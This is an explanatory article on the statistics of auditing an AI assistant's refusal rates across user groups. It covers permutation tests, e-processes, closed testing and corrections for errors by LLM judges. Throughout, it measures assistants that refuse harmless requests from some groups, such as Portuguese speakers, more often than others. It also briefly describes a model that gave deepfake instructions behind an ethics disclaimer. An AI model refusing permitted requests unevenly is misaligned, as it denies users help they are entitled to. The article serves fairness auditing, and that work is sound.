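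*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, says that when few clusters are treated, adding untreated clusters doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A *jackknife*, which recalculates the estimate with each cluster left out in turn, gives a better variance estimate. But *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) tested it on comparisons of groups before and after a change and found that, with few treated clusters, it could still reject a true null hypothesis far too often.

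The missing information has to come from further assumptions, and Alvarez and colleagues describe two main sources. The auditor can use the other languages to judge how large a shock normally is. This assumes that Portuguese is no more volatile than the other languages, and it usually requires many of them. The auditor can also compare this month's gap with the Portuguese gap in many earlier months, which assumes that the past resembles the present. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) adjusts the cut-off for clusters that differ in variability, but comparing one language with four still allows only five arrangements.

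Randomisation is a better solution for questions about an update. If a random half of the Portuguese speakers get the new version, the popular prompt reaches both halves, and a rise of the same size in both cancels out when the versions are compared. The level difference remains uncertain because both halves share the shock.

### Testing every week

A company that tests fresh, independent data every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the assistant treats everyone alike. A Bonferroni correction would lower the weekly cut-off to about 0.001. This works, but the company has to fix the number of tests in advance, and each week's test has less power. Repeatedly testing one growing log also raises the risk of a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues note that an auditor who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true null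 hypothesis eventually.

The system also changes between tests. Among the riskiest tenth of prompts in Kireyev's data, three successive versions of GPT-4 refused 11%, 42% and 26%. Pooling records from different versions can hide a difference between groups or create one, as in two invented cases:

| | Old version | New version | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden difference** | | | |
| Portuguese speakers | 6% | 2% | 4% |
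| Everyone else | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| **Created difference** | | | |
| Portuguese speakers | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 2% | 10% | 4% |

In the first case, both groups send half of their requests to each version. In the second, Portuguese speakers send three-quarters of their requests to the new version and everyone else sends one-quarter.

Adding the version to the model and shuffling only within versions removes the created difference. But if the company chose to give Portuguese speakers the stricter version first, this adjustment also removes a difference the company is responsible for. The adjustment doesn't reveal the hidden difference either, because the extra refusals on one version still cancel the missing refusals on the other. The auditor has to find that difference by testing each version separately, or by testing for an effect difference with the version as the treatment.

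### Betting against a hypothesis

An *e-process* lets an auditor check the evidence after every record and stop at any time. It is a sequence of nonnegative numbers E₁, E₂, E₃, …, each calculated from the data so far. Its defining property is that if the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of E when the auditor stops is at most 1, whatever stopping rule the auditor uses.

E is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so no strategy makes a profit on average. A large E is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

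The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when E reaches 20, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as E reaches 20. The gambler's expected fortune is then at least 20 times the probability of ever reaching 20. Under the null hypothesis, the expected fortune can't exceed 1, so that probability is at most 1/20. This result is known as *Ville's inequality*.

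Suppose a company claims that its assistant answers at least 80% of medical questions correctly, and the auditor bets that the true figure is 60%. After each answer, the auditor multiplies E by the probability of that result under the bet, divided by its probability under the claim:

- correct answer: 0.6/0.8 = 0.75
- wrong answer: 0.4/0.2 = 2

If the accuracy is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, the gambler loses money on average.

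| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| E | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 | 36 |

The auditor can reject the claim after the eighth answer. Reaching 20 would typically take about 29 answers if the true accuracy were 60%, and about ten if it were 40%.

A company can carry E over from one week to the next, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% however long the testing continues, but a long good period makes later problems hard to detect. After 45 correct answers and five wrong ones, E is about 0.00008, and it would take 18 wrong answers in a row for E to reach 20.

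One solution is to start a new bet at every step and add up all the fortunes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to monitor AI systems, including a tool that writes clinical notes. With a threshold of 1,000, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 observations on average, but the chance of *ever* raising one is no longer limited. The method learns from past data what kind of change to bet on, and compares new data with a sample from before any change. The guarantee is exact only as that sample becomes very large, but 30 records were enough in the paper's experiments. On three real data sets, monitors that adapted their bets detected changes faster than fixed ones. The method assumes independent observations, so repeat users and shared shocks can mislead it too.

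### An audit with two opposed null hypotheses

Auditors often look for failures by trying a few cases, following up on anything suspicious and stopping when they have seen enough. An ordinary test isn't valid after such a search. Zhou and colleagues use e-processes for adaptive audits so that the auditor can freely choose the cases and when to stop.

They give every answer a score, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A *failure mode* is a subgroup that makes up at least a minimum share of requests, 5% in their experiments, and has an average score below a threshold q. They test two null hypotheses that can't both be true:

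- **The model's null:** there is no failure mode.
- **The auditor's null:** by the time the auditor has examined a set number of cases, m, the search will have settled on subgroups that score below q.

Rejecting the model's null means that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means only that it has passed this audit. At most one of the two nulls is true, so the auditor can test both at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing.

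At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it and scores the answer. To test the model's null, the auditor bets that the subgroup scores below q, as in the example above. The stake can depend on everything seen so far, including an estimate of how badly the subgroup does. Some versions of the method also spread the stake over many possible starting points, because an auditor may need time to find a failure mode. The auditor's null is different because an auditor who has found nothing might still succeed on the next attempt. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this null can do better than guessing before the m-th case.

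Passing the audit rules out all failure modes only if the auditor's search would eventually find any that exist, which is guaranteed only in the limit of large m. The results also assume that scores are independent given the requests, and that the auditor draws cases at random from subgroups that really are above the minimum size. An auditor who writes test cases, or has a language model generate them, may not know how common such cases are among real users.

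Zhou and colleagues' first experiment simulated which of 448 difficult science questions an AI system would answer correctly. The threshold was 85%. One simulated system had no failure mode, and three did badly in chemistry, with the worst getting only 25% to 40% of the chemistry questions right. An automated auditor learned from the text of the questions which ones to try next, up to a limit of 250. It detected failures more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, and did best when it adapted its bets and spread them over several starting points. No method reported a failure mode in the system that had none.

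An auditor that already knew where the failure mode was reached conclusions fastest, sometimes after only 15 to 25 answers. The paper's headline figure of 20 observations is therefore realistic when the failure is large and the auditor has a good idea of where to look. The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. These passes were correct only in the sense that the searches had not found it, and someone who heard only that the system had passed could easily misunderstand the result.

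The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without access to the category labels as such. However, the 2,268 human judgements came from only 81 notes. If some notes are harder than others, errors in the same note are correlated, and the experiment doesn't show how well the guarantee holds in that case.

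An audit of refusals would usually need many more than 20 cases. Suppose the standard is a refusal rate of at most 6% and a group's true rate is 12%. If the auditor bets on exactly 12%, each refusal doubles E and each answer multiplies it by 0.94. Even if the auditor knows which group to check, E typically takes about 120 requests to reach 20.

Those requests should come from about 120 different users. An e-process lets the auditor choose the next case based on past results, but the bet on that case must still be fair if the null hypothesis is true. If the auditor draws another request from the same user after a refusal, a second refusal is more likely than the group's overall rate implies, so E can grow even when the group meets the standard. An auditor with several requests per user can avoid this by drawing users at random and placing one bet on each.

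## What happens when the model or the labels are wrong?

If the auditor's model leaves out something about the requests, or the log records users or refusals incorrectly, the test can reject when the assistant treats every group alike, or pass when it treats them differently. A larger log reduces chance differences but not these errors. Even with correct data, shuffling can give the wrong cut-off if outcomes vary more in some groups than in others.

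### Groups that send different requests

Suppose the assistant refuses 13% of medical questions and 3% of all other requests, whatever the user's language. Medical questions make up 20% of the requests from Portuguese speakers and 9% of everyone else's. The refusal rates are then

- Portuguese speakers: 0.20 × 13% + 0.80 × 3% = 5%
- everyone else: 0.09 × 13% + 0.91 × 3% = 3.9%

These are the rates in the company's log, so the gap the auditor noticed could come entirely from differences in what people ask about. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. If the log records the type of request, the auditor can add it to the model. The model then predicts 5% for Portuguese speakers, and T for that group averages zero.

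Now suppose the feature is a harmless word that the safety filter wrongly flags as the name of a drug, rather than a medical question. The word appears in 20% of requests from Portuguese speakers and 9% of everyone else's. All the numbers are the same as before, and adding the feature to the model removes the gap again, but this time the adjustment hides a fault in the filter, a problem called *included-variable bias*. The auditor can't tell the two cases apart from the refusal data, and so has to decide whether the feature is a good reason to refuse.

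Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, illustrate the second problem with a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The Duke Power Company promoted only employees with a high school diploma, which few of its Black employees had and which had little to do with job performance. Controlling for diplomas in a regression would have shrunk the measured racial gap by treating the unjustified rule as a legitimate explanation. Postcodes are harder to classify because they stand in for race in a segregated city but can also carry information that a decision-maker has good reason to use.

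Jung and colleagues replace the list of controls with a single one, the risk that would justify the decision. They estimate this risk from everything in the data, including group membership. They compare groups at equal risk, then check how sensitive the result is to unrecorded factors. They applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, where the risk was the probability that the person carried a weapon. At equal risk, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than White people. The gap was substantially larger than in a regression that controlled for everything on record.

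For refusals, the risk would be the probability that an answer does harm. The auditor could ask reviewers to judge a random sample of requests without seeing the user's traits or the assistant's reply. The auditor would then train a model on their judgements and use the predicted risk as the only control in the level test. A request with the misread word would have a low predicted risk, so the control would no longer hide the extra refusals. The result would then depend on the reviewers, who may be biased.

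Jung and colleagues explain why comparing the share of each group's refusals that were justified, without a risk model, can mislead. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. White applicants have a chance of either 95% or 50%, and Black applicants have a chance of either 99% or 50%. The bank applies one rule to everybody, but its White borrowers repay 95% of the time and its Black borrowers 99%, as if it held Black applicants to a higher standard. Similarly, if one group's harmful requests are more blatant than another's, that group's refusals will look better justified even if the assistant applies the same standard to both.

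### What randomisation secured

Random assignment balances even unrecorded traits between the arms of a trial. Chen and colleagues note that it also makes the probability of treatment known. A randomised version change has the same advantages. Without randomisation, the auditor has to assume what it would have guaranteed. For example, Dukes and colleagues' tests of uneven effects require that every kind of person could have received either treatment and that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and the outcome.

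Randomising the version doesn't make the user groups alike. Suppose the new version raises the refusal rate for medical questions by 5 percentage points in every language. Portuguese speakers ask more of these questions, so their overall refusal rate rises by 1 point, compared with 0.45 points for everyone else. With enough data, the effect test correctly detects this difference, but the cause is the subject of the requests rather than the users' language.

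### Orthogonalised scores

Even when the log records the right features, the auditor has to estimate how much they affect refusals. Suppose the auditor estimates the refusal rate for medical questions from older data and gets 12% instead of 13%. Portuguese speakers sent 480 of these questions, and the residual for each is 0.01 too high. Together these errors add 4.8 to T, about half its standard deviation.

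*Orthogonalising* the score removes this error. For each type of request k, the auditor subtracts the share of Portuguese speakers among requests of that type, x̄ₖ, from the 0-or-1 column for Portuguese speakers:

T* = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ₖ)(yᵢ − p̂ₖ)

Portuguese speakers sent 480 of the 4,584 medical questions, or 10.5%, so each of their questions gets a weight of 0.895 and each of the others gets −0.105. The weights sum to zero over all 4,584 questions, so an error in p̂ₖ that affects them all equally doesn't change T*.

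Hemerik, Goeman and Finos (2019), in *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions*, use the general form of this correction, the *effective score*. From each record's score residual, it subtracts the part that the score residuals for the model's other parameters can predict:

sᵢ* = sᵢ − I₁₂I₂₂⁻¹uᵢ

Here uᵢ lists the record's score residuals for the other parameters, such as the main effects. I₂₂ holds the variances and covariances of those residuals, and I₁₂ holds their covariances with sᵢ. If the auditor fits the main effects to the same log by maximum likelihood, the total doesn't change, because the uᵢ sum to zero. The individual contributions still change, which matters for any method that uses them to estimate how much the total varies by chance.

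The correction protects only against errors in features in the model. If the log doesn't record which requests are medical, the model has a single refusal rate and T* contains the whole false gap. According to Hemerik and colleagues, omitting a feature that is unrelated to the trait often only adds noise, but omitting one that is related usually makes the test give wrong answers, even with unlimited data. Whether a request is medical is unrelated to the trait if, for example, medical questions make up 10% of every group's requests.

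### Groups whose outcomes vary by different amounts

Suppose a company has 10,000 users. The assistant refuses 20% of requests from 500 of them and 2% of requests from the other 9,500. The company gives a random half of each group a new version that changes nothing. An effect test should reject 5% of the time, but one that uses plain shuffling rejects about 35% of the time.

The model includes a main effect for the group, so each treatment residual is (y − p)(z − ½). Its variance is p(1 − p)/4, which is 0.04 in the small group and 0.0049 in the large one. T is the sum of the small group's residuals.

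Shuffling gives the small group 500 residuals drawn from the whole pool. The average variance in the pool is (500 × 0.04 + 9,500 × 0.0049)/10,000 = 0.00666. The shuffled T therefore has a variance of 500 × 0.95 × 0.00666 = 3.16, where 0.95 corrects for drawing without replacement. Its standard deviation is 1.78.

The real T contains only the small group's residuals, which vary much more. Their variances add up to 500 × 0.04 = 20. However, the model also estimates the new version's average effect from these data. The large group's variances add up to 46.55, so the small group supplies 20/66.55, or 30%, of the information for that estimate. Fitting the effect therefore removes part of the small group's chance deviation and leaves 70% of its variance, which is 14.0, for a standard deviation of 3.74.

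The true standard deviation is therefore 2.1 times the one estimated by shuffling. A cut-off of 1.96 shuffled standard deviations is only 0.93 true standard deviations, and a normal variable falls farther than that from its mean 35% of the time.

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, give the general result. Ignoring the fitted effect, the difference between two groups' averages has a variance of

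σ²_A/n_A + σ²_B/n_B

while shuffling gives, in a large sample,

σ²_A/n_B + σ²_B/n_A

Shuffling therefore divides each group's variance by the *other* group's size. The two formulas agree only if the groups are equally large or equally variable. When the smaller group is more variable, as it is here, the test rejects too often and can even lead the auditor to report a difference in the wrong direction.

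If the rates were reversed, with the assistant refusing 2% of requests from the small group and 20% from the large one, the test would almost never raise a false alarm. But it would also miss an effect difference of four true standard errors about 91% of the time, whereas a correct test would detect it 98% of the time.

The simplest level test, which compares two proportions, doesn't have this problem. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that plain shuffling is valid there, because a yes-or-no outcome with the same average in both groups also has the same variance. The problem returns when the model includes the type of request. In the example with medical questions, Portuguese speakers send more of the requests whose outcomes are harder to predict, so their residuals vary more. With plain shuffling, a level test that adjusts correctly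 for the type of request then rejects about 7% of the time instead of 5%. Shuffling only among requests of the same type brings the rate back to 5%.

### Studentised permutation

Chung and Romano's remedy is to *studentise* the statistic. The auditor divides the difference between the groups by its own estimated standard error,

S = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(s²_A/n_A + s²_B/n_B)

where s²_A and s²_B are the variances observed in each group. The auditor recalculates both the difference and the standard error in every shuffle. Both the real S and the shuffled S then have a standard deviation of about 1 in large samples, even if the groups vary by different amounts. If the two groups have identical distributions, the test remains exact at any sample size.

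DiCiccio and colleagues brought the studentised permutation test to fairness audits. In one simulation, a model's errors were uncorrelated with a protected trait but varied much more at some values of the trait than at others. With the nominal false-positive rate set at 5%, FairTest, an existing auditing tool that used plain shuffling, wrongly reported a correlation 75% of the time, while the studentised test did so 4% of the time.

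Another of their simulations is closer to an audit of refusals. It compared false-negative rates, the share of actual positive cases that a classifier misses, in two groups of 200 people. The classifier missed 10% in both, but one group had about 160 positive cases and the other about 40. Plain shuffling puts about 100 positive cases in each group, so it underestimates how much the rate varies in the group with only 40. It wrongly found a difference 12% of the time, compared with 5% for the studentised test. An auditor who compares how often the assistant refuses *harmless* requests could make the same mistake, because groups of equal size may send different numbers of harmless requests.

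For the 10,000 users, simple studentising overcorrects because its standard error treats the residuals as independent and does not account for the part of the deviation that the fitted effect absorbed. The effective score accounts for this by using the contributions (xᵢ − 0.30)sᵢ, where 0.30 is the small group's share of the information (its share of the users is 5%).

| Method | Assumed standard deviation of T (true value 3.74) | False alarms in a 5% test |
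|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffling | 1.78 | 35% |
| Studentised shuffling | 4.26 | 2.6% |
| Effective score | 3.74 | 5% |

The auditor can get a p-value from the effective score by repeatedly flipping the signs of its contributions at random and adding them up again. *Inference in generalized linear models with robustness to misspecified variances* (De Santis, Goeman and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is valid in large samples however wrong the model's variances are, as long as its predicted averages are right. The paper also divides each flipped total by its own standard deviation, which improves the error rate in small samples. Unlike the flips in the Freedman–Lane null, these never create artificial outcomes. Hemerik and colleagues show that the contributions don't have to be symmetric if there are enough of them, so when refusals are rare, the method works better on a large log than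 on a group of 50 users. *Robust confidence intervals for generalized linear models* (2026) extends the method to confidence intervals, which indicate how large a difference might be.

Correcting each trait's statistic separately isn't enough for a global test of many traits, because the groups' variances also affect how the statistics are correlated. According to *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021), the quadratic statistic requires a covariance matrix that doesn't pool the groups' variances. For the maximum statistic, the auditor also has to *prepivot*, which means converting the statistic to a probability with a bootstrap estimate of its distribution before comparing it with the results from the shuffles.

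### When the auditor has to guess the group

Many logs don't record age, gender or ethnicity, so an auditor may infer them from names, locations or writing style. Suppose 60% of the users whom the auditor labels as members of a group really belong to it, and 95% of those labelled as non-members really don't. The assistant refuses 8% of members' requests and 4% of everyone else's. The labelled groups then have rates of

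- labelled members: 0.60 × 8% + 0.40 × 4% = 6.4%
- labelled non-members: 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.2%

The true gap of 4 points appears as 2.2. In general, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.60 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.55. If there is no true gap, the observed gap is also zero on average, so random labelling mistakes reduce power but don't cause false alarms. If the auditor had to infer with this accuracy which 2,400 users speak Portuguese, the chance of detecting their one-point difference would fall from 66% to about 27%.

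An auditor who knows the true membership of a sample of users can estimate the factor of 0.55 and divide by it. This also divides the standard error by 0.55, so it corrects the size of the gap but doesn't restore the lost power. Probabilities can avoid the need for such a correction. If q is a well-calibrated probability that a user belongs to the group, and m and n are the refusal rates of members and non-members, then

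expected refusal rate = n + (m − n)q

and the slope of a regression of refusals on q estimates the true gap.

Both remedies assume that, among actual members, the assistant refuses those who look like members no more often than those who don't. This is doubtful when the assistant sees the same cues as the auditor. Suppose the assistant reacts only to writing style, refusing 8% of users who have a certain style and 4% of those who don't, and the auditor labels the 10% of users with that style as members. The observed gap is 4 points. With the accuracy given above, 57% of actual members and 4% of non-members have the style, so the true gap between them is 2.1 points. Dividing the observed gap by 0.55 raises the estimate to 7.3 points, further from the true gap.

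Labels inferred from the requests can make a gap appear between groups that the assistant treats the same. Suppose a classifier treats slang as a sign of youth, although younger and older users of this assistant use slang equally often. If the assistant refuses requests with slang more often, users labelled young will have a higher refusal rate even though users who are actually young won't. The auditor would do better to infer traits from information the assistant never received, or to test writing style directly and report any gap as a difference between styles.

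### When another model labels the refusals

A large log needs an automated *judge*, usually a language model that reads each reply and labels it as a refusal or an answer. Suppose the assistant refuses 4% of requests in every language and the judge catches every refusal. It also wrongly flags 4% of the answers to Portuguese speakers and 1% of the answers to everyone else. The measured rates are

- Portuguese speakers: 4% + 0.96 × 4% = 7.8%
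- everyone else: 4% + 0.96 × 1% = 5%

A gap of nearly 3 points appears even though there is no real difference, and in the company's log it would be about six standard errors. False flags have such a large effect because refusals are rare. With 24 answers for every refusal, wrongly flagging 1% of answers as refusals changes the measured refusal rate more than missing 10% of refusals does.

Recent work on multilingual safety suggests that judges make more mistakes in some languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had Gemma-4-31B-IT label refusals in English and five Indian languages, and had a native speaker of each Indian language check 320 labels. Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement) was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 of the 320 labels. Four prompts accounted for 46 of those rejections,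 so one misunderstanding can cause errors in many records.

The study also found that the judge and a second model, GPT-6 Luna, agreed about as well in Telugu as in the other languages, with a kappa of at least 0.86 in each. An auditor who only compared models with each other would have missed the problem.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges that separated compliance from refusal matched human labels more than 85% of the time in most languages, but did notably worse in Igbo. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports higher refusal rates in African languages with one judge than with another, possibly in part because the second judge cut off long inputs. When refusals are rare, a judge can miss all of them and still have high overall agreement. In the company's log, a judge that labelled every reply an answer would be right 96% of the time.

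Some mistakes depend on how the reply is written. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request in Telugu for help with an unauthorised deepfake advertisement. One model gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the reply because of that section.

The effect test is partly protected against the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of Portuguese speakers' answers on both versions, the false flags cancel out of the treatment residuals. But the judge may miss more refusals in one language than in another. If it catches 95% of refusals in English and 60% in Telugu, with 1% false flags in both, the same 2-point rise in refusals appears as 1.9 points in English and 1.2 in Telugu. The protection also fails if the new version's phrasing causes the judge to make more errors.

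### Correcting the judge

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists have used for imperfect medical tests since 1978. For refusals, it is

corrected rate = (flagged rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of real refusals that the judge flags and q₀ is the share of real answers that it passes. The auditor estimates both from a sample that people have labelled. For the Portuguese speakers, the formula gives (0.0784 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.96 + 1 − 1) = 0.04, and for everyone else (0.0496 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.99 + 1 − 1) = 0.04. The false gap disappears.

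This correction works only if each group gets its own error rates. If both groups were given the average false-flag rate of 2.5%, the corrected rates would be 5.5% and 2.5%, and the false gap would be slightly larger than before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which two language models were compared on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The raw judgements put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a lead. Fiedler compared models rather than groups of users, but the same formula applies to both.

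Separate corrections for the two models avoided the false certainty but gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which was 0.09 for Gemma, so it greatly magnified small errors in the estimated rates. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and adjusts them by the difference between the judge's average on the full data and on the labelled sample, relying less on the judge when the judge is poor. PPI++ gave the right direction, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times too large. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or uneven.

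Correcting the errors of even a good judge takes many human labels if refusals are rare. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives mistakes on real answers a weight of (1 − θ)² and mistakes on real refusals a weight of θ², where θ is the refusal rate. At a 4% refusal rate, the weights are 0.92 and 0.0016, so almost all the uncertainty comes from estimating how often the judge wrongly flags real answers as refusals. If people check 500 real answers in each of the two language groups, the corrected gap has a standard error of about one percentage point, even if the judge has labelled millions of records. To detect a true one-point gap 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 3,700 checked answers per group.

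To use the correction in a score-residual test, the auditor can replace each label with a number whose average is right:

ỹ = (label + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, a flagged reply still counts as 1, but an unflagged one counts as −0.042 for a Portuguese speaker and −0.010 for anyone else. These small negative values offset the false flags. The corrected outcomes vary by different amounts in the two groups, so the auditor can't use plain shuffling. Shuffling also leaves out the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁ that comes from the human-labelled sample, so the auditor has to add it separately, for example by resampling that sample.

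*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) recalibrates a judge's confidence for many groups at once, based on multicalibration. It covers judges that choose the better of two replies, and it defines groups by the replies' order, length and source model rather than by who the users are. One of its theorems, also useful for auditing user groups, shows that the recalibration method can directly limit the judge's bias in a group if it is given each case's group membership. Without that information, some bias can remain when the available features don't fully capture either group membership or the judge's errors. An auditor who suspects that a judge is worse in Telugu should therefore include language as an explicit input to the recalibration method.

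All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the reviewers make mistakes, q₀ and q₁ measure only how well the judge agrees with the reviewers. The auditor can correct for this if the reviewers' own error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent when replies are hard to classify, such as one that declines the request but gives most of the information. If such replies are more common in one language, the judge and the reviewers could make the same mistakes there, and the corrected rates would still show a false gap.

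## What can an auditor conclude from a rejection or from a pass?

If the records are independent and the labels are correct, a rejection is evidence that the system treats at least one listed group differently. It doesn't identify the group, show whether the system treats it worse or better, or measure the difference. A pass shows even less, because the system may treat the groups alike or the log may be too small to reveal a difference.

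A rejection by the quadratic test doesn't show which countries deviate from the benchmark, in which direction, or by how many percentage points. Suppose the statistic for the 20 countries with 2,400 users each is 40, which gives a p-value of 0.005. One country's refusal rate might be 5 standard errors above or below the 4% benchmark, with only chance deviations elsewhere, or all 20 countries might deviate by 1.4 standard errors. The statistic can be the same in all these cases because it adds up squared deviations, measured in standard errors. The difference in percentage points also depends on the size of the log, since 5 standard errors are 2 points in this log but 0.2 points in one 100 times larger.

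Ajarra and Basu (2026) argue in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that an audit has to identify which group the system favours and which it disadvantages, so they keep the sign of the difference between every pair of groups. The maximum statistic partly does this, because the auditor can see which group produced it. Among the 20 separate countries, the auditor can name any country beyond the cut-off, just as in a Bonferroni comparison. But if groups overlap, a group may have the largest deviation only because it shares many members with the group that has the problem.

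### Testing each group after a rejection

If an auditor follows a rejection by testing each group separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be well above 5%. The global test guards against this when no group differs, because the auditor then reaches the separate tests only 5% of the time. But suppose the assistant refuses users in one country far too often and treats users in the other 19 correctly. The global test almost always rejects, and each of those 19 countries then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%.

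An exception applies when the auditor compares three groups with one another. Goeman and Solari (2021), in *Comparing Three Groups*, point out that if two of the three pairs are equal, the third must be equal too. So if any difference exists, at most one pair is equal, and only that comparison can raise a false alarm. With four groups, A can equal B while C equals D, so two comparisons can raise false alarms. The exception also doesn't apply when the auditor compares three groups with a fixed benchmark. Two groups can match the benchmark while the third deviates, and the chance of a false alarm is then almost 10%.

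Whether a global rejection is enough depends on the auditor's question. Goeman and Solari note that it can be informative on its own when the groups are levels of one scale, since it shows that the scale matters. When the groups are nationalities, researchers nearly always want to know which ones differ.

### Closed testing

Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published a general solution called *closed testing* in 1976. The auditor tests the hypothesis for each country and every joint hypothesis, such as "neither Brazil nor Mexico deviates from the benchmark". Each test uses the 5% level without correction. The auditor concludes that Brazil deviates only if the tests reject every hypothesis that includes Brazil.

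*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) gives a short proof that this procedure controls false alarms. The joint hypothesis covering exactly the countries that match the benchmark is true, so its test rejects it at most 5% of the time. The auditor cannot name any of those countries without first rejecting this hypothesis. The chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however many countries match the benchmark.

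The table shows the quadratic statistic for two invented audits of three countries. In the first, the standardised deviations are 2.6 for Brazil, 1.0 for Mexico and 0.4 for Peru. In the second, all three are 1.8. Each entry is the sum of the squared deviations, and bold entries exceed the cut-off.

| Countries in the hypothesis | Cut-off | Deviations of 2.6, 1.0 and 0.4 | Deviations of 1.8 each |
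|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Mexico and Peru | 7.81 | **7.92** | **9.72** |
| Brazil and Mexico | 5.99 | **7.76** | **6.48** |
| Brazil and Peru | 5.99 | **6.92** | **6.48** |
| Mexico and Peru | 5.99 | 1.16 | **6.48** |
| Brazil | 3.84 | **6.76** | 3.24 |
| Mexico | 3.84 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| Peru | 3.84 | 0.16 | 3.24 |

With the unequal deviations, the tests reject all four hypotheses that include Brazil, so the auditor can identify Brazil as a country whose users the assistant treats differently. Its deviation is positive, which shows that the assistant refuses users there too often.

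With deviations of 1.8 each, the auditor can't conclude that any particular country deviates from the benchmark. But for every pair, the tests reject the hypothesis that both countries match it. If two countries did match, the hypothesis for that pair would be true, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at least two of the three deviate. A Bonferroni correction would not have detected any deviation.

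Goeman and Solari turn this into a general rule. For any set of groups, the number that match the benchmark is at most the size of the largest subset whose joint hypothesis the procedure didn't reject. These limits hold for all sets at once, so the auditor can choose which groups to investigate after seeing the results. Heller (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, mentions a related use, setting a lower limit on how many of several studies reproduced a finding. An auditor could do the same across products or months.

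The quadratic statistic is often a poor choice for naming single groups. Suppose Brazil deviates by 2.6 standard errors and the other two countries by zero. The sum of squares for all three is 6.76, below the cut-off of 7.81, so the auditor can't name Brazil. With the maximum statistic, the cut-off for three countries is 2.39, so the auditor can name Brazil. Another comment on the paper, also titled *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012), notes that tests based on the maximum tend to have more power for single hypotheses in closed testing. The gap widens with more groups. If 19 of 20 countries show typical chance deviations, the remaining one must deviate by about 4.5 standard errors before the auditor can name it with the quadratic statistic, compared with about 3 with the maximum.

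Closed testing also needs many tests. Twenty countries have 1,048,575 joint hypotheses, but a shortcut avoids testing most of them when the countries are independent. To decide whether to name Brazil, the auditor only has to test it alone, then with the country that has the smallest deviation, then with the two smallest, and so on. If the tests reject all 20 of these hypotheses, they would also reject every other joint hypothesis that includes Brazil. Overlapping groups are harder, because the cut-off for each joint hypothesis depends on the correlations between its groups.

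### Bounds and flags for each group

An auditor can also skip the global test and calculate a confidence limit for every group. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès define a group's disparity as its average outcome minus a target, such as the overall refusal rate. Their resampling method gives a cut-off, t*, for the largest scaled error among all groups. The lower limit for a group is

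observed disparity − t* × (scaling factor for the group's size)

In about 95% of audits, the error is at most t* for every group, so all the limits hold at once. The auditor can tell which groups differ, in which direction, and by at least how much.

With the simplest scaling factor, the margin grows with the inverse square of a group's share of the log, so a group with 5% of the records has a margin 100 times as wide as one with 50%. An ordinary standard error would be only about three times as large. A rescaled version behaves like the ordinary standard error for groups above a minimum share, which was 1% in the paper's experiments. In the company's log, 1% is 480 users. A group of 50 would still have a margin about 90 times as wide as that of a group of 480, so its limits would be useless.

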